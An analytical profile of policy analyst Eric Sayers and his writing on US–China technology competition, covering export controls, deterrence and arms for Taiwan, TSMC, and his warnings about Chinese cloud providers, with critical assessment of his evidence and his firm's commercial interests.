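# Eric Sayers on US–China technology competition

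## Who Eric Sayers is and how he describes the change in US policy

Eric Sayers is a policy analyst in Washington who writes about US strategy in Asia and US–China competition over technology. He is a nonresident fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a centre-right think tank, and a managing director at Beacon Global Strategies, a firm that advises companies on national security. He has discussed technology in a handful of short pieces, some with co-authors, and in a few remarks to journalists. All of these concern a reversal in US policy. The United States encouraged trade and investment with China for about three decades after the Cold War, then began in 2018 to restrict both in a growing number of technologies.

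### Career and employer

Sayers took a degree in strategic studies in Singapore and worked in defence policy before moving into technology policy. According to Beacon Global Strategies' profile *Eric Sayers*, he advised Representative Randy Forbes, a Virginia Republican, on defence from 2011 to 2014. He then joined the majority staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee, where he ran the Asia-Pacific portfolio and advised the chairman, John McCain, until 2016. He next worked with Admiral Harry Harris, the head of US Pacific Command, which oversees American forces across the region; Defense One's author page *Eric Sayers* dates that work to 2016–2018. He joined Beacon in January 2018. He has also held outside posts at AEI and at another think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), whose page *Eric Sayers* lists him as a former adjunct senior fellow.

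Sayers leads the Indo-Pacific Practice at Beacon Global Strategies, whose business bears on how to read him. The firm describes its work as "advising leading companies on national security issues", and it offers, according to its *Practice Areas*, to help companies in semiconductors, critical minerals and energy storage anticipate new export rules. Beacon launched the Indo-Pacific Practice in December 2021. Its announcement, carried in IndraStra's *New Indo-Pacific Practice Launched by Beacon Global Strategies* (2021), said that tariffs, export controls and investment restrictions were about to reshape business with China and with US allies. When the firm opened a separate export control practice, Beacon Global Strategies (2026) quoted Sayers saying the team would help clients "turn regulatory complexity into strategic advantage". The Intercept (2015) reported that Beacon's clients were a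 mystery and that the firm said it did not lobby.

Sayers therefore has a commercial interest in companies believing that the restrictions are numerous and will last, which is what he writes. This does not clearly give him a reason to favor stricter or looser rules, since a chip company that buys Beacon's advice may well lose sales when the rules tighten. But because Beacon's client list is private, outsiders cannot tell whether a measure he discusses affects a company that pays his firm.

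### The policy terms

The earlier US policy, usually called "engagement", was to increase trade and contact with China in the hope that the country would become richer, freer and more cooperative. It was part of a wider doctrine of trade liberalisation that, Stars and Stripes (2023) reported, prevailed for nearly three decades after the Cold War and that President Joe Biden's trade policy rejected. "Decoupling" means deliberately reducing economic ties between the two countries, either broadly or in chosen sectors. By April 2022, Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”* (2022) judged that a partial decoupling in technology was well under way, and warned that Washington, without a clear strategy, was more likely to do too much than too little.

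Export controls are among the main tools. These government rules forbid sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or require a licence to do so. Most apply to particular products, but the Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which exports need a special licence. Bateman, in *Countering Unfair Economic Practices*, describes the list as preventing designated Chinese companies from obtaining US technology, and recalls that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo once told Congress it could also "level the playing field for the American worker". A security tool can thus serve an economic purpose, and the companies it affects have reason to ask which purpose it is being used for.

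What officials and analysts call "protect and promote" combines controls ("protect") with investment in American and allied capacity ("promote"). The usual reason for wanting both, given in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026), is that controls can delay China's progress but cannot by themselves secure a lasting US lead. Sayers made the same distinction in 2021 and 2022, using the words "defensive" and "offensive".

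The best-known defensive step came on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued two rules on China. According to the bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the rules aimed to restrict China's ability to buy and make certain high-end chips with military uses. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) also names supercomputers as a target.

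Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing* sorts the new controls by type:

- new entries on the control list, which brought more products under a licence requirement;
- wider "foreign direct product" rules, which extend US controls to some goods made abroad with American technology;
- controls on end users and end uses, which depend on who will receive an item and what they will do with it;
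- limits on what US persons may do to support the restricted activities.

CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* explains that the rules in practice stopped the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. Miller & Chevalier's *Biden Administration Issues New Export Controls Rules Targeting China's Semiconductor* describes a change to the Entity List criteria that made it easier to add Chinese organisations. The bureau linked these measures to a goal that National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan had set three weeks earlier, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" (quoted in Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items*, 2022).

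US policy has since both tightened and loosened. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a Commerce rule from that November against Chinese developers renting US computing power in overseas data centres. At the time, Washington was also licensing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

### The essay of February 2021

Sayers gave his fullest account of the policy change three weeks after Biden took office, in *Thoughts on the Unfolding U.S.-Chinese Competition* (Sayers, 2021). The article, published in the online defence and foreign policy magazine *War on the Rocks*, consists of eighteen short observations. Sayers mixes reports on how Washington had changed with advice on what it should do next, often within one paragraph.

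Sayers recalls that a decade earlier the congressman he worked for had to press the House Armed Services Committee for hearings on China's military modernisation, while hearings on Iraq and Afghanistan took place monthly if not weekly. By 2021 both parties put China near the top of the agenda. Sayers attributes the change mainly to Beijing's conduct under Xi Jinping towards the Uighurs, Hong Kong and Taiwan, and towards countries such as India, Australia and Japan.

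Sayers opens by comparing the handover from Donald Trump to Biden with the early Cold War, when Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy each inherited the rivalry with the Soviet Union and gave it their own emphasis. He argues that a contest that may last decades benefits from both parties having led it. He expected Biden to build on Trump's approach, working more through allies and investing more in domestic technology. He calls the shift in policy under Trump "long overdue" and credits the administration with diagnosing the problem and dropping the idea that Washington had to choose between competing and cooperating with Beijing. But he describes Trump himself as inconsistent, self-serving and transactional, a president who praised Xi and saw a trade deal as a key to re-election. He also advises against using the phrase "new Cold War", because Asian governments might join coalitions on supply chains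 or technology standards, but not if Washington presents them as Cold War policy.

Sayers next sorted Democratic foreign policy experts into three camps. "Competitors" wanted the contest with China to drive US foreign policy as a whole. "Centrists" distrusted Beijing but preferred tactical adjustments and wanted to keep room for cooperation on climate, pandemics and arms control. "Optimists" did not see China as a critical threat. He wrote that many competitors and several senior centrists were in the new administration, while most optimists were outside it. He therefore expected quick movement on domestic competitiveness and human rights, where all the camps agreed, but was much less certain about the defence budget and selective decoupling.

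Sayers thought the new consensus could last because it was so broad, including Republicans and Democrats, defence and technology specialists, career officials, investors and some business leaders. He conceded that its members disagreed on particular policies, and later in the essay he wrote that the security and business communities perhaps diverge most at the Commerce and Treasury departments. The consensus he described was that China should be a priority, which leaves open the harder question for technology policy of how much trade to give up.

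Sayers urges Asia specialists to resist partisanship and members of Congress to keep legislating across party lines. He argues that the goal of policy is to advance American interests, not to have a good relationship with Beijing. In his view, Washington should accept strain in the relationship if limiting the harm China can do requires it, while holding regular official talks to avoid military instability. He reports that Congress had moved from an "education phase" to acting so quickly that staff had to work to keep bills sound. He also predicted that senators would question nominees about China well beyond the usual security posts, at departments such as Treasury, Commerce, Justice, Education and Energy.

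In the second half of the essay, Sayers warns that 5G networks, data from Chinese-owned apps, smart-city systems and mobile payment platforms will give Beijing new ways to pressure other countries. He is concerned about particular kinds of economic ties to China, rather than economic ties in general. He proposes "collective resilience", in which governments work together to reorganise sectors of their trade with China so that coercion has less effect. He had already made the case for this with a co-author, Brad Glosserman.

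Sayers's most consequential claim is that the true nature of the competition "may be economic and technological". He calls this an uncomfortable conclusion for someone who had spent most of his career on military policy in the Pacific. If he is right, the Commerce and Treasury departments may matter most, because they hold many of the legal powers over exports and investment, and Congress should examine their nominees accordingly. He argues that if the competition centres on technology, Washington should focus mainly on degrading military-civil fusion, China's strategy of breaking down the barriers between its civilian economy and its defence sector so that commercial advances strengthen its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). To counter this strategy in 2020, he writes, the Trump administration restricted visas for researchers linked to the PLA, identified companies that worked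 with the Chinese military, limited exports to them and investment in them, and used the Justice Department's legal tools.

Yet he also thought policy had become lopsided. Congress and the Trump administration had spent their effort almost entirely on a "defensive" agenda of restricting Chinese investment in America and exports of key technology to China. In late 2020 Congress began to add an "offensive" one:

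- more money for the National Science Foundation;
- incentives for making chips in the United States;
- support for open radio access networks, a design for mobile networks that could offer affordable alternatives to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company.

Sayers wanted a surge in this second agenda and expected Biden to keep most of the restrictions alongside it. Both happened. The CHIPS Act of 2022 put public money into American chipmaking, and new rules that October went further than the restrictions Trump had left. Sayers does not address an objection current at the time, that restrictions might speed up the development of the Chinese industries they aim to slow. Knight (2020) had raised it three months earlier in *One Big Challenge for Biden?*, a *Wired* article that quotes him.

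Sayers also applies the lesson of Huawei to digital currency. Washington had treated telecoms as a matter of regulation and commerce while Beijing treated it as national security, and he expected Washington to make the same mistake with electronic payment. If China's digital currency spread around the world, it could challenge the dollar's central role and give Beijing more data on its users. He suggests developing credible alternatives, tracing the ties between US companies and the Chinese firms involved, and restricting the currency's use in the United States. This is the most speculative part of the essay, since it depends on global adoption that had not happened.

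Nearly all the remaining observations are advice. Washington should build overlapping coalitions around specific interests instead of asking countries to join an anti-China bloc. The next National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main planning document, should name China as the top priority. The Pentagon should strengthen the forces stationed close to China, and Washington should deepen relations with Taiwan for their own sake rather than as part of its China policy. In closing, Sayers judged that Biden's team would keep Trump's broad approach but change the priorities and methods.

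### The article and the remark of 2022

A year later he returned to the subject in *Foreign Policy* with Ivan Kanapathy, then a colleague at Beacon, who became the National Security Council's senior director for Asia in January 2025 (Beacon Global Strategies, 2025). Sayers and Kanapathy (2022) wrote *U.S. Peppers China With New Restrictions* for business readers, and its opening pages describe policy without recommending any. They argue that new limits on exports, imports, direct investment and financial securities were "fundamentally reshaping" the economic relationship in sectors from telecommunications and semiconductors to data security and financial services. They say Biden's approach hardly differed from Trump's and that Congress broadly agreed with the White House.

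Sayers and Kanapathy begin their chronology in early 2018, with Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods. Washington justified the tariffs by pointing to industrial subsidies, forced technology transfer and state-sponsored theft of intellectual property. Under new laws that year, the government expanded export controls, vetted foreign investment in strategic industries more strictly, and restricted procurement of equipment and services from five Chinese technology companies, most prominently Huawei. Sayers and Kanapathy again describe an offensive agenda alongside the defensive one, with Congress moving to fund technology, manufacturing and defence. They also describe non-regulatory pressures on companies, such as shifting public opinion and investors' questions about human rights in supply chains. They expected these trends to continue through 2022, and the US government issued the chip rules eight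 months later, in October.

In December 2022 Sayers told Politico that Biden's measures were "a grand departure from a three-decade strategy". Here too he describes the size of the break with engagement without saying whether Biden was right to make it. In 2021, however, he had placed the "tectonic shift" under Trump, and in February 2022 he had found the two administrations much alike. These statements are consistent if Biden was extending a departure that Trump had begun. Sayers may also have thought that the October rules went further than anything Trump had done, but a single quoted phrase is not enough evidence to attribute that view to him.

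## Technology, the military balance and Taiwan

Sayers has made far more detailed proposals about bases, missiles and submarines than about chips or artificial intelligence. Between 2019 and 2023, usually with a co-author, he argued that the United States was losing its military advantage in the western Pacific and had to restore it within a few years. Most of the technology he wanted to use already existed.

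### How deterrence by denial works

In "Seizing the Advantage in the Asia-Pacific", a December 2020 chapter for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, Sayers and retired rear admiral Mark Montgomery wrote that China had spent 25 years building forces designed to threaten American ships and aircraft. Meanwhile, the United States had kept most of its Asian forces in Japan and South Korea. They feared that the PLA could seize an objective in a lightning attack, leaving the United States to accept the result or fight a high-risk war to reverse it.

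Washington could try to deter such an attack by threatening to punish China afterwards, or by making the attack unlikely to succeed, which is called deterrence by denial. In *Rising to the China Challenge*, Ratner, Kliman and colleagues (2019) prefer denial because Beijing may accept substantial losses to get what it wants. CNAS produced this assessment to meet a congressional requirement, and Sayers was one of its thirteen lead authors.

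Put together from his articles, the reasoning has four steps:

1. China begins by firing missiles at the few large bases the United States depends on, so that the PLA can reach its objective before American forces can respond.
2. If US forces have spread out over many sites, enough of them survive.
3. The survivors attack Chinese ships and land targets early enough to delay or break up the operation.
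4. Chinese planners foresee this and cannot promise a quick success, so their leaders do not order the attack.

The least certain part of the argument is that Chinese leaders would hold back. They would do so only if they noticed the American preparations and cared more about the odds of success than about the political damage from waiting.

Denial does not require the United States to be stronger everywhere. In Defense One's *Countering China's Military Challenge, Today* (2021), Sayers and Abraham Denmark, a former Pentagon official for East Asia, called the goal of dominating the PLA in all domains and regions "foolhardy". In CSIS's *Conservative Players* (2019), an interview alongside Zack Cooper of AEI, Sayers had already said that the United States could not sustain primacy without spending $1 trillion a year, which he thought impossible.

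The military budget has since reached about $1 trillion, according to Kavanagh (2026), although inflation accounts for part of the rise. Kavanagh doubts that Washington can afford the further spending needed to keep both a credible deterrent and a force able to defeat an invasion of Taiwan. That supports Sayers's view that primacy is out of reach, but it also casts doubt on whether Washington can afford denial.

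### Bases, missiles and money

Sayers and Denmark wanted diversification, distribution (operating from many places) and resiliency. They proposed building new facilities on the Pacific islands of Yap, Palau and Tinian, strengthening airfields in northern Australia and Japan, and reviving the defence cooperation agreement with the Philippines.

Diversification means having several ways to carry out the same mission. The Air Force, Navy, Marine Corps and Army would all deploy anti-ship and land-attack missiles, launched from the air, land, sea surface and under water. The duplication is deliberate, because it gives the PLA more to find and destroy.

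Resiliency is the ability to keep fighting after taking losses. They proposed a land-based version of the Navy's Aegis air and missile defence system for Guam, whose air base gives bombers and tankers reach across the region. They thought the Pentagon could install it within the decade at fairly low cost, freeing at least three destroyers for other work.

The chapter with Montgomery has the longest list of forces:

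- **Submarines:** The authors expected the attack submarine fleet to shrink from 51 to 42 by 2027, 24 fewer than war plans required. They wanted to extend the life of older boats, raise construction gradually to three a year, and base a fifth and eventually a sixth submarine in Guam.
- **Aircraft:** They suggested moving strike fighters from Okinawa to northern Japan, beyond the range of most of China's short- and medium-range missiles. F-35 fighters would go to Misawa, also in northern Japan.
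- **Missiles:** Mobile ground launchers would rotate through Japan, the Philippines and Australia if those governments agreed. Long-range bombers and unmanned vessels would add to the network.

To pay for such work, Sayers wanted a Pacific Deterrence Initiative modelled on a fund that had put $22 billion into European defence since Russia attacked Ukraine in 2014. With Randall Schriver, who had recently left the Pentagon's top post for the region, he suggested in *The Case for a Pacific Deterrence Initiative* starting at about the level of the European fund's first two years, $985 million and $789 million (Sayers and Schriver 2020). Nine months later, Sayers and Montgomery asked for 1 per cent of the defence budget, or about $7.5 billion a year based on the $750 billion budget Sayers had cited in 2019.

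Congress created the Initiative but gave it no dedicated money. Dustin Walker, who had helped develop it as a Senate aide, explains in *Show Me the Money* (2022) that it became a "budget display", in which the Pentagon labels spending it has already planned. A later budget request would raise the total by 16 per cent to $11.7 billion and, Just Security reports, meet all of Indo-Pacific Command's requirements for the first time. That is the scale of funding Sayers wanted, but where the Pentagon is relabelling existing plans, a higher total does not necessarily mean new money for runways and fuel stores.

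### Arms for Taiwan

Days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Sayers and Walker argued in Defense One's *Send More Aid to Taiwan, Before It's Too Late* (2022) that Washington should have sent Ukraine more weapons before the invasion and should not repeat the mistake with Taiwan. They supported proposals in Congress for $2–3 billion a year in Foreign Military Financing, which gives governments grants and loans to buy American weapons, and asked for at least $1 billion immediately. In return, they expected Taiwan to spend more on its own defence and to choose weapons that exploit its geography and offset China's advantages.

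They also argued that the aid would provoke Beijing no more than the $750 million arms sale Biden had proposed the previous August. The comparison is not convincing, because their programme would cost several times as much each year and American taxpayers would pay for weapons that Taiwan used to buy itself.

*Taiwan's big stake in Washington's budget battles*, published in Defense News in September 2023, made more modest and precise requests than before. It called for $500 million in financing for Taiwan for the coming year, compared with $113 million in the Senate's bill, and for Congress to reserve another $300 million for Taiwan from a separate global request. It also sought two sums of $1.5 billion to replace weapons that the president sends from American stocks. Biden had used $345 million of that year's $1 billion authority, and the article argued that the armed services would resist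 giving up more weapons unless they could expect replacements.

They wanted the aid to go first to munitions, because Taiwan is an island close to China and probably could not receive deliveries during a war the way Ukraine had. They also cited Xi's goal of having the military ready to invade by 2027, which does not mean he has decided to attack.

Washington has since used all the tools they recommended. Swaine (2025) counts $1.5 billion in weapons from US stocks, and more than $28 billion in arms sales notified to Congress between 2015 and 2025. But money is only one obstacle. FDD (2026) reports that Taiwan's parties compromised on a special defence budget well below the $40 billion the ruling party had proposed. The State Department had also reportedly stalled approval of some of the weapons before a meeting between Trump and Xi, a delay that more American financing would not have prevented.

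### AI and chips in the military argument

AI plays a small part in these proposals. Sayers and Schriver mentioned it once, in a list of Pentagon research that also included hypersonic weapons and intermediate-range missiles. They supported the research but said it was for the military of the 2030s and beyond and did not address the problems commanders would face in 2025. Sayers and Denmark likewise saw few new capabilities that the Pentagon could field within a few years in numbers large enough to change the military balance. By 2023, Sayers and Walker were praising Taiwan's plans for AI-enabled weapons and drones, which suggests Sayers no longer thought military AI would matter only from the 2030s on.

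In the CNAS assessment, Ratner and colleagues go further and call for research on AI that could recognise targets, process information and help sensors and networks cope with jamming or cyberattacks. They warn that private companies now lead in AI, that some will not work with the Pentagon, and that the Pentagon is slow to adopt what they develop. They also recommend securing semiconductor supply chains and agreeing with other countries on export controls for chipmaking equipment. Because the assessment has thirteen lead authors, it is weak evidence of how much importance Sayers himself gives these issues.

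Sayers said in the CSIS interview that digital issues would be a centre of gravity in the competition, along with military power. His main concern, as in his 2021 essay, was that China could use 5G networks to coerce other countries. He also mentioned military-civil fusion. But in the interview and the articles he wrote with a single co-author, he does not explain how better chips or AI would help either side in a battle over Taiwan. He gives much more weight to airfields, fuel, missiles and munitions.

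### A near-term plan in a long contest

Sayers and Denmark warned of a "temporal planning trap", in which the Pentagon prepares for the China of 2035 and neglects the PLA of 2025. Yet two months earlier, in his February 2021 essay, Sayers had written that US–China competition might last decades and be mainly economic and technological.

The two positions are compatible. Sayers and Schriver group decisions by how soon they take effect. Moving existing forces takes one to six months, building up bases and supplies takes two to five years, and developing new technologies and major weapons takes ten to fifteen. They argue that the Pentagon neglected the middle period, and that advanced fighters and submarines are of little use without runways, fuel and munitions. A war lost in the 2020s could decide Taiwan's future before long-term research produced results.

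It is difficult to fund both kinds of spending because they compete for the same budget. Sayers and Schriver reply that improvements to bases and supplies are cheap relative to their effect. This is plausible for fuel stores and runways, but much less plausible for submarines, which are expensive and take years to build. Most boats ordered after 2020 could not have filled the gap that Sayers and Montgomery expected in 2027. Only moving existing boats and extending their service lives would have helped by then.

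China did not invade Taiwan in 2025. Sayers's warnings described what the PLA might be able to do, so the absence of an invasion does not prove them wrong. It does not show that deterrence worked either, because Beijing may never have planned to attack then. In 2019 Ratner and colleagues thought the regional balance might tip towards China by the late 2020s or early 2030s, so the period of greatest concern may still lie ahead.

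### TSMC and the reasons to defend Taiwan

Taiwan also matters to the technology contest because of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, or manufacturer of chips designed by others. TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's leading-edge chips, according to Schell, Diamond and Ellis in *Washington, Taipei, and Beijing*. *TSMC's Silicon Shield*, from the Wisconsin School of Business, puts the company's share of the whole foundry market at 65 per cent and says it makes virtually all the advanced AI chips for companies such as Nvidia and Google. A blockade could stop finished chips from leaving the island and supplies from reaching the factories. An invasion could also destroy the factories or leave China in control of them.

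Sayers does not mention TSMC or semiconductors in his articles on arming Taiwan, his article with Denmark or his chapter with Montgomery. He has supported American chipmaking for other reasons. In 2019 he told CSIS that free-market conservatives needed to accept a federal role in research and development, though he avoided calling it industrial policy. By 2021 he also wanted chipmaking incentives like those the CHIPS Act provided a year later.

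Taipei Times (2025) reports that, with the Act in force, the US chip industry's trade association expects planned investments to give the United States almost 30 per cent of world capacity for chips below 10 nanometres by 2032. That category covers several generations of chips, so the American share of the newest ones could be much smaller. TSMC is investing $165 billion in Arizona, but the Stimson Center expects Taiwan to keep making most advanced chips for the foreseeable future. If Taiwan's supply were lost, the Arizona plants could replace only part of it.

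The "silicon shield" is the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack. CSET's *Taiwan's Flagship Chip Maker Charts a Future Beyond Taiwan* (2026) describes how TSMC's expansion in the United States is challenging the belief that chips alone can protect Taiwan.

Some American writers treat the risk to chip supplies as a further reason to defend Taiwan. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, cites a 2021 AEI report by Hal Brands and Michael Beckley as an example. Sayers also has a post at AEI, but that does not show that he shares this view.

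The case against going to war for chips is strong. The fighting would probably stop production even if the United States won, and a war between two nuclear powers could do far more harm than losing the supply. Stockpiles and factories elsewhere are a safer way to reduce dependence on Taiwan's chips. The case is weaker against spending on deterrence, which is meant to prevent the war. But deterrence that relies on American intervention works only if Beijing believes the United States would fight, so the United States still has to consider whether Taiwan is worth a war.

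Sayers does not answer this objection, and his argument does not depend on chips. He and Walker justify aid to Taiwan as a way to keep the peace, reassure allies and oppose forcible changes to the status quo. The aid they propose would help Taiwan defend itself whether or not Washington intervened. The plans for American bases and missiles depend more on Washington's willingness to intervene, because those forces would deter China only if Beijing expected a president to use them.

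## Chinese cloud companies and the role of allies

Sayers's most detailed technology proposal concerns cloud computing. Cloud providers rent out computing power and data storage from their own data centres, and the three largest, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google, are American. In *Don’t let China take over the cloud*, an op-ed in the Washington newspaper The Hill, Montgomery and Sayers (2023) warned that Chinese companies could end that lead within years. Montgomery, a retired admiral, also co-wrote Sayers's 2020 chapter on Pacific forces.

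### Why the cloud matters

Montgomery and Sayers begin with Huawei. Most Americans, they write, assumed that the US campaign against its 5G equipment in 2019 had finished the company. Instead it became a leading cloud provider, and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were following it abroad. Their case that this endangers the United States has four steps:

1. AI, 5G, robotics, self-driving vehicles and biotechnology all run on the cloud.
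2. Beijing subsidises its cloud providers, so they can charge less than their rivals. They can also add cloud services to the 5G networks that Chinese companies have already built, and offer them to governments cheaply.
3. Customers whose systems follow Chinese standards become more reliant on Chinese technology for whatever they buy next.
4. Chinese intelligence law obliges providers to cooperate with government requests. Beijing could therefore obtain stored data without the owner's consent and use it for commercial or military purposes.

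CSIS's *An Overview of Global Cloud Competition* makes much the same case, sometimes in nearly the same words, so neither text independently supports the other. The fourth step describes a legal power, but the op-ed gives no example of Beijing using it on a cloud provider's customers. Encryption also limits what a provider can read, although CSIS points out that patterns of use may still interest an intelligence service. The dependence in the third step is real, but it comes with any provider, since a company that builds its systems on AWS will also find it costly to leave.

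The op-ed's evidence comes mainly from two regions. In Southeast Asia, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent ran more availability zones (separate data-centre sites within a provider's network) than AWS, Google or Microsoft, and planned to invest hundreds of millions of dollars more. In Latin America, Chinese providers were growing by more than 60 per cent a year. Huawei had doubled its cloud customers there in 2021 and had two data centres in Mexico and others in Peru, Chile, Argentina and Brazil. Montgomery and Sayers wrote that if this pace continued without urgent action, the United States could lose its lead "in a matter of years, rather than decades".

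These site counts and growth rates reveal little about market share. A provider can open many sites and attract few customers, and 60 per cent growth from a small base may add less business than slower growth at a large rival. CSIS's *Cloud Computing in Southeast Asia and Digital Competition with China* found that American companies still dominated that region's market, even though Tencent and Huawei claimed to have more data centres there. CSIS's overview also described China's share of the market outside China as small, which the op-ed does not mention.

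### Market shares since 2023

Three years later, American companies still lead. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates for the third quarter of 2026. AWS had 26 per cent of world spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent. Alibaba had 4 per cent, roughly its share for several years, and Huawei and Tencent had about 1 per cent each. AWS lost three percentage points in a year, but Google gained three, and the two newcomers to the top ten, SpaceX and Anthropic, are also American. Alibaba's cloud revenue from outside customers grew by 45 per cent, slower than the market's 55 per cent.

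Other measures give the Chinese companies larger shares. Fierce Network's *China’s cloud and AI giants build a parallel tech universe* cites estimates by the research firm Gartner that, in 2024, Alibaba had 7.2 per cent of the market for rented computing infrastructure alone and Huawei had 4.1 per cent. Alibaba Cloud (2026), also citing Gartner, claims to be the largest such provider in Asia Pacific, with 22.5 per cent of the market in 2025. But all these figures appear to include China, where the Chinese companies do most of their business, so their share abroad must be lower.

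Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, come closer to measuring Chinese companies' position abroad. They used public information to look for the operators of 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. Weighted by investment, American companies operated 48 per cent of the projects, while Chinese companies, even counting projects inside China, operated 5 per cent. The estimate is rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the investment, stopped collecting data in 2024, and think they undercounted Chinese companies. Even so, Chinese companies were the only identified operators, by value, in just eight countries, compared with 26 for American companies. The Chinese projects were concentrated in Africa and South Asia.

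The trend in some regions fits the op-ed better. Alibaba's share of the Southeast Asian market rose from 3.7 per cent in 2018 to 15.2 per cent in 2023. Huawei's public cloud revenue outside China grew by more than 50 per cent in 2024, according to Fierce Network. Prensa Latina's *Huawei boosts leadership in cloud services for Latin America* (2026) reports that the company will expand AI computing services in Brazil and Mexico. In September 2026 Alibaba announced its first cloud regions in Turkey, Finland and the Netherlands, according to *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Ma, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Alibaba Cloud's European push continues with first public cloud region* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the Dutch region opened within weeks, with two data centres.

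Alibaba's work in Senegal shows how such expansion can bring little profit at first. The company built a cloud platform there for the 2026 Youth Olympics and will hand it over afterwards to become the country's national cloud. An Alibaba vice-president told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that the project would barely break even. He also said international work was probably under 5 per cent of his division's business but took nearly half its resources (Chen (2026), in *从“赛事云”到“国家云”，海外专有云成中国云厂商新战场*). This resembles the pattern Montgomery and Sayers describe, although companies everywhere accept thin margins to enter a new market, and the interview does not mention a subsidy.

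The warning looks wrong so far as a forecast about the world market. Three years of data cannot refute it, though, because "a matter of years" has no end date and the forecast applied only if Washington failed to act. The warning is more persuasive for Southeast Asia and parts of Africa, where Chinese companies could become the main supplier without threatening the American lead worldwide.

### The remedies and who would gain

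Montgomery and Sayers wanted a government-wide effort like the one against Huawei's 5G business. Their main proposals were:

- stricter Entity List action against particular providers, including Huawei and Alibaba;
- a US cloud strategy, with investment in trusted infrastructure at home and abroad, including in countries that may not be the most profitable for American companies;
- incentives to make graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, in the United States, with further production in reliable countries nearby;
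- an agreement among allied governments on trusted cloud infrastructure, which each would write into its own rules;
- finance from multilateral development banks for secure cloud services, including their running costs, and training for officials in emerging markets on buying from trusted providers;
- resistance to data-localisation rules, which require companies to keep data inside a country, where these push out American providers or favour Chinese ones.

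The finance proposal is the best supported by evidence. CSIS reports that governments in Africa, Asia and South America know the security risks but care more about economic growth, so warnings alone will not change what they buy. Aid for communications fell by 25 per cent between 2006 and 2019. Development banks that Washington helps to fund sometimes paid for Huawei projects because the banks' rules favoured the lowest price.

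Entity List action is less suited to the problem because it would make American technology harder for Alibaba to buy but would not stop a bank in Jakarta from renting Alibaba's servers. The 5G campaign is also a mixed precedent. CSIS found that Huawei still supplied most telecoms equipment in the developing world, where Montgomery and Sayers were most worried about Chinese cloud providers.

Most of these measures would also help AWS, Microsoft and Google. Export restrictions would weaken their competitors, public finance and purchasing rules would bring them customers, and fewer localisation laws would lower their costs. Montgomery and Sayers are open about part of this, asking Washington to support including American providers in allied countries' digital infrastructure. The op-ed's byline gave Sayers's post at AEI but omitted his job at Beacon, which would have been useful for readers to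 know. The omission is not evidence that a client influenced the op-ed. The security argument could still be right, but the companies' commercial interest is a reason to ask whether a cheaper remedy, such as encryption or using several providers, would protect customers equally well.

Other governments may not trust American providers. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws compelling their companies to hand over data wherever they store it. CSIS replies that American companies can challenge such requests in independent courts, and that the United States does not spy to help its companies win business. These differences are substantial, but CSIS also concedes that Washington needs to rebuild trust after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, and that Southeast Asian audiences may have similar, unspoken worries about the United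 States.

In Europe, these worries are now shaping legislation. The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act in June 2026 to reduce dependence on foreign providers, and the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) records complaints, mostly from outside the EU, that it is discriminatory. According to Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026), the proposal's four-tier scheme for sensitive government work sets standards that American companies cannot meet, because the US CLOUD Act gives American authorities a claim on the companies' data. Courts cannot resolve a second fear, that Washington could cut off a service altogether. Adshead's *Data dive* (2026) links new European and British measures to American use of an AI "kill switch".

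American business groups have resisted. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Heiber argues in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* (2026) that shutting American companies out of sensitive work undermines the partnership that transatlantic security depends on. Slashdot's *US Tech Giants Warn Europe* (2026) reports a study that put the cost of the proposed law at €115 billion over ten years. The study was done for a lobby group whose members include Amazon and Google. These companies have an obvious interest in a high figure, though moving government systems to new providers would certainly be expensive.

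The European proposal exposes a conflict in the op-ed's programme. Rules based on whose law a provider must obey would presumably keep Alibaba away from sensitive European data, as Montgomery and Sayers want, but they would also keep AWS away. An allied agreement on trusted infrastructure would therefore require Washington to accept limits on its own access to data. The op-ed moves some way towards this by endorsing principles on government access to private data set by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies.

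### Collective resilience

Three years before the op-ed, Sayers set out a wider view of allies in *Forget Decoupling*, a 2020 Pacific Forum article he wrote with Brad Glosserman, an American analyst based in Tokyo. It makes the full case for "collective resilience", the joint reorganisation of trade with China that Sayers recommended again in his 2021 essay.

They point to countries that Beijing has punished economically, including South Korea, after it agreed to host an American missile defence system, and Australia, after it endorsed an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19. They argue that no country can withstand this pressure alone or make everything it needs. They add that many governments unwilling to join a military coalition or criticise China's human rights record would still cooperate against economic coercion. Companies would have to take part too, by reconsidering how they deal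 with the Chinese authorities.

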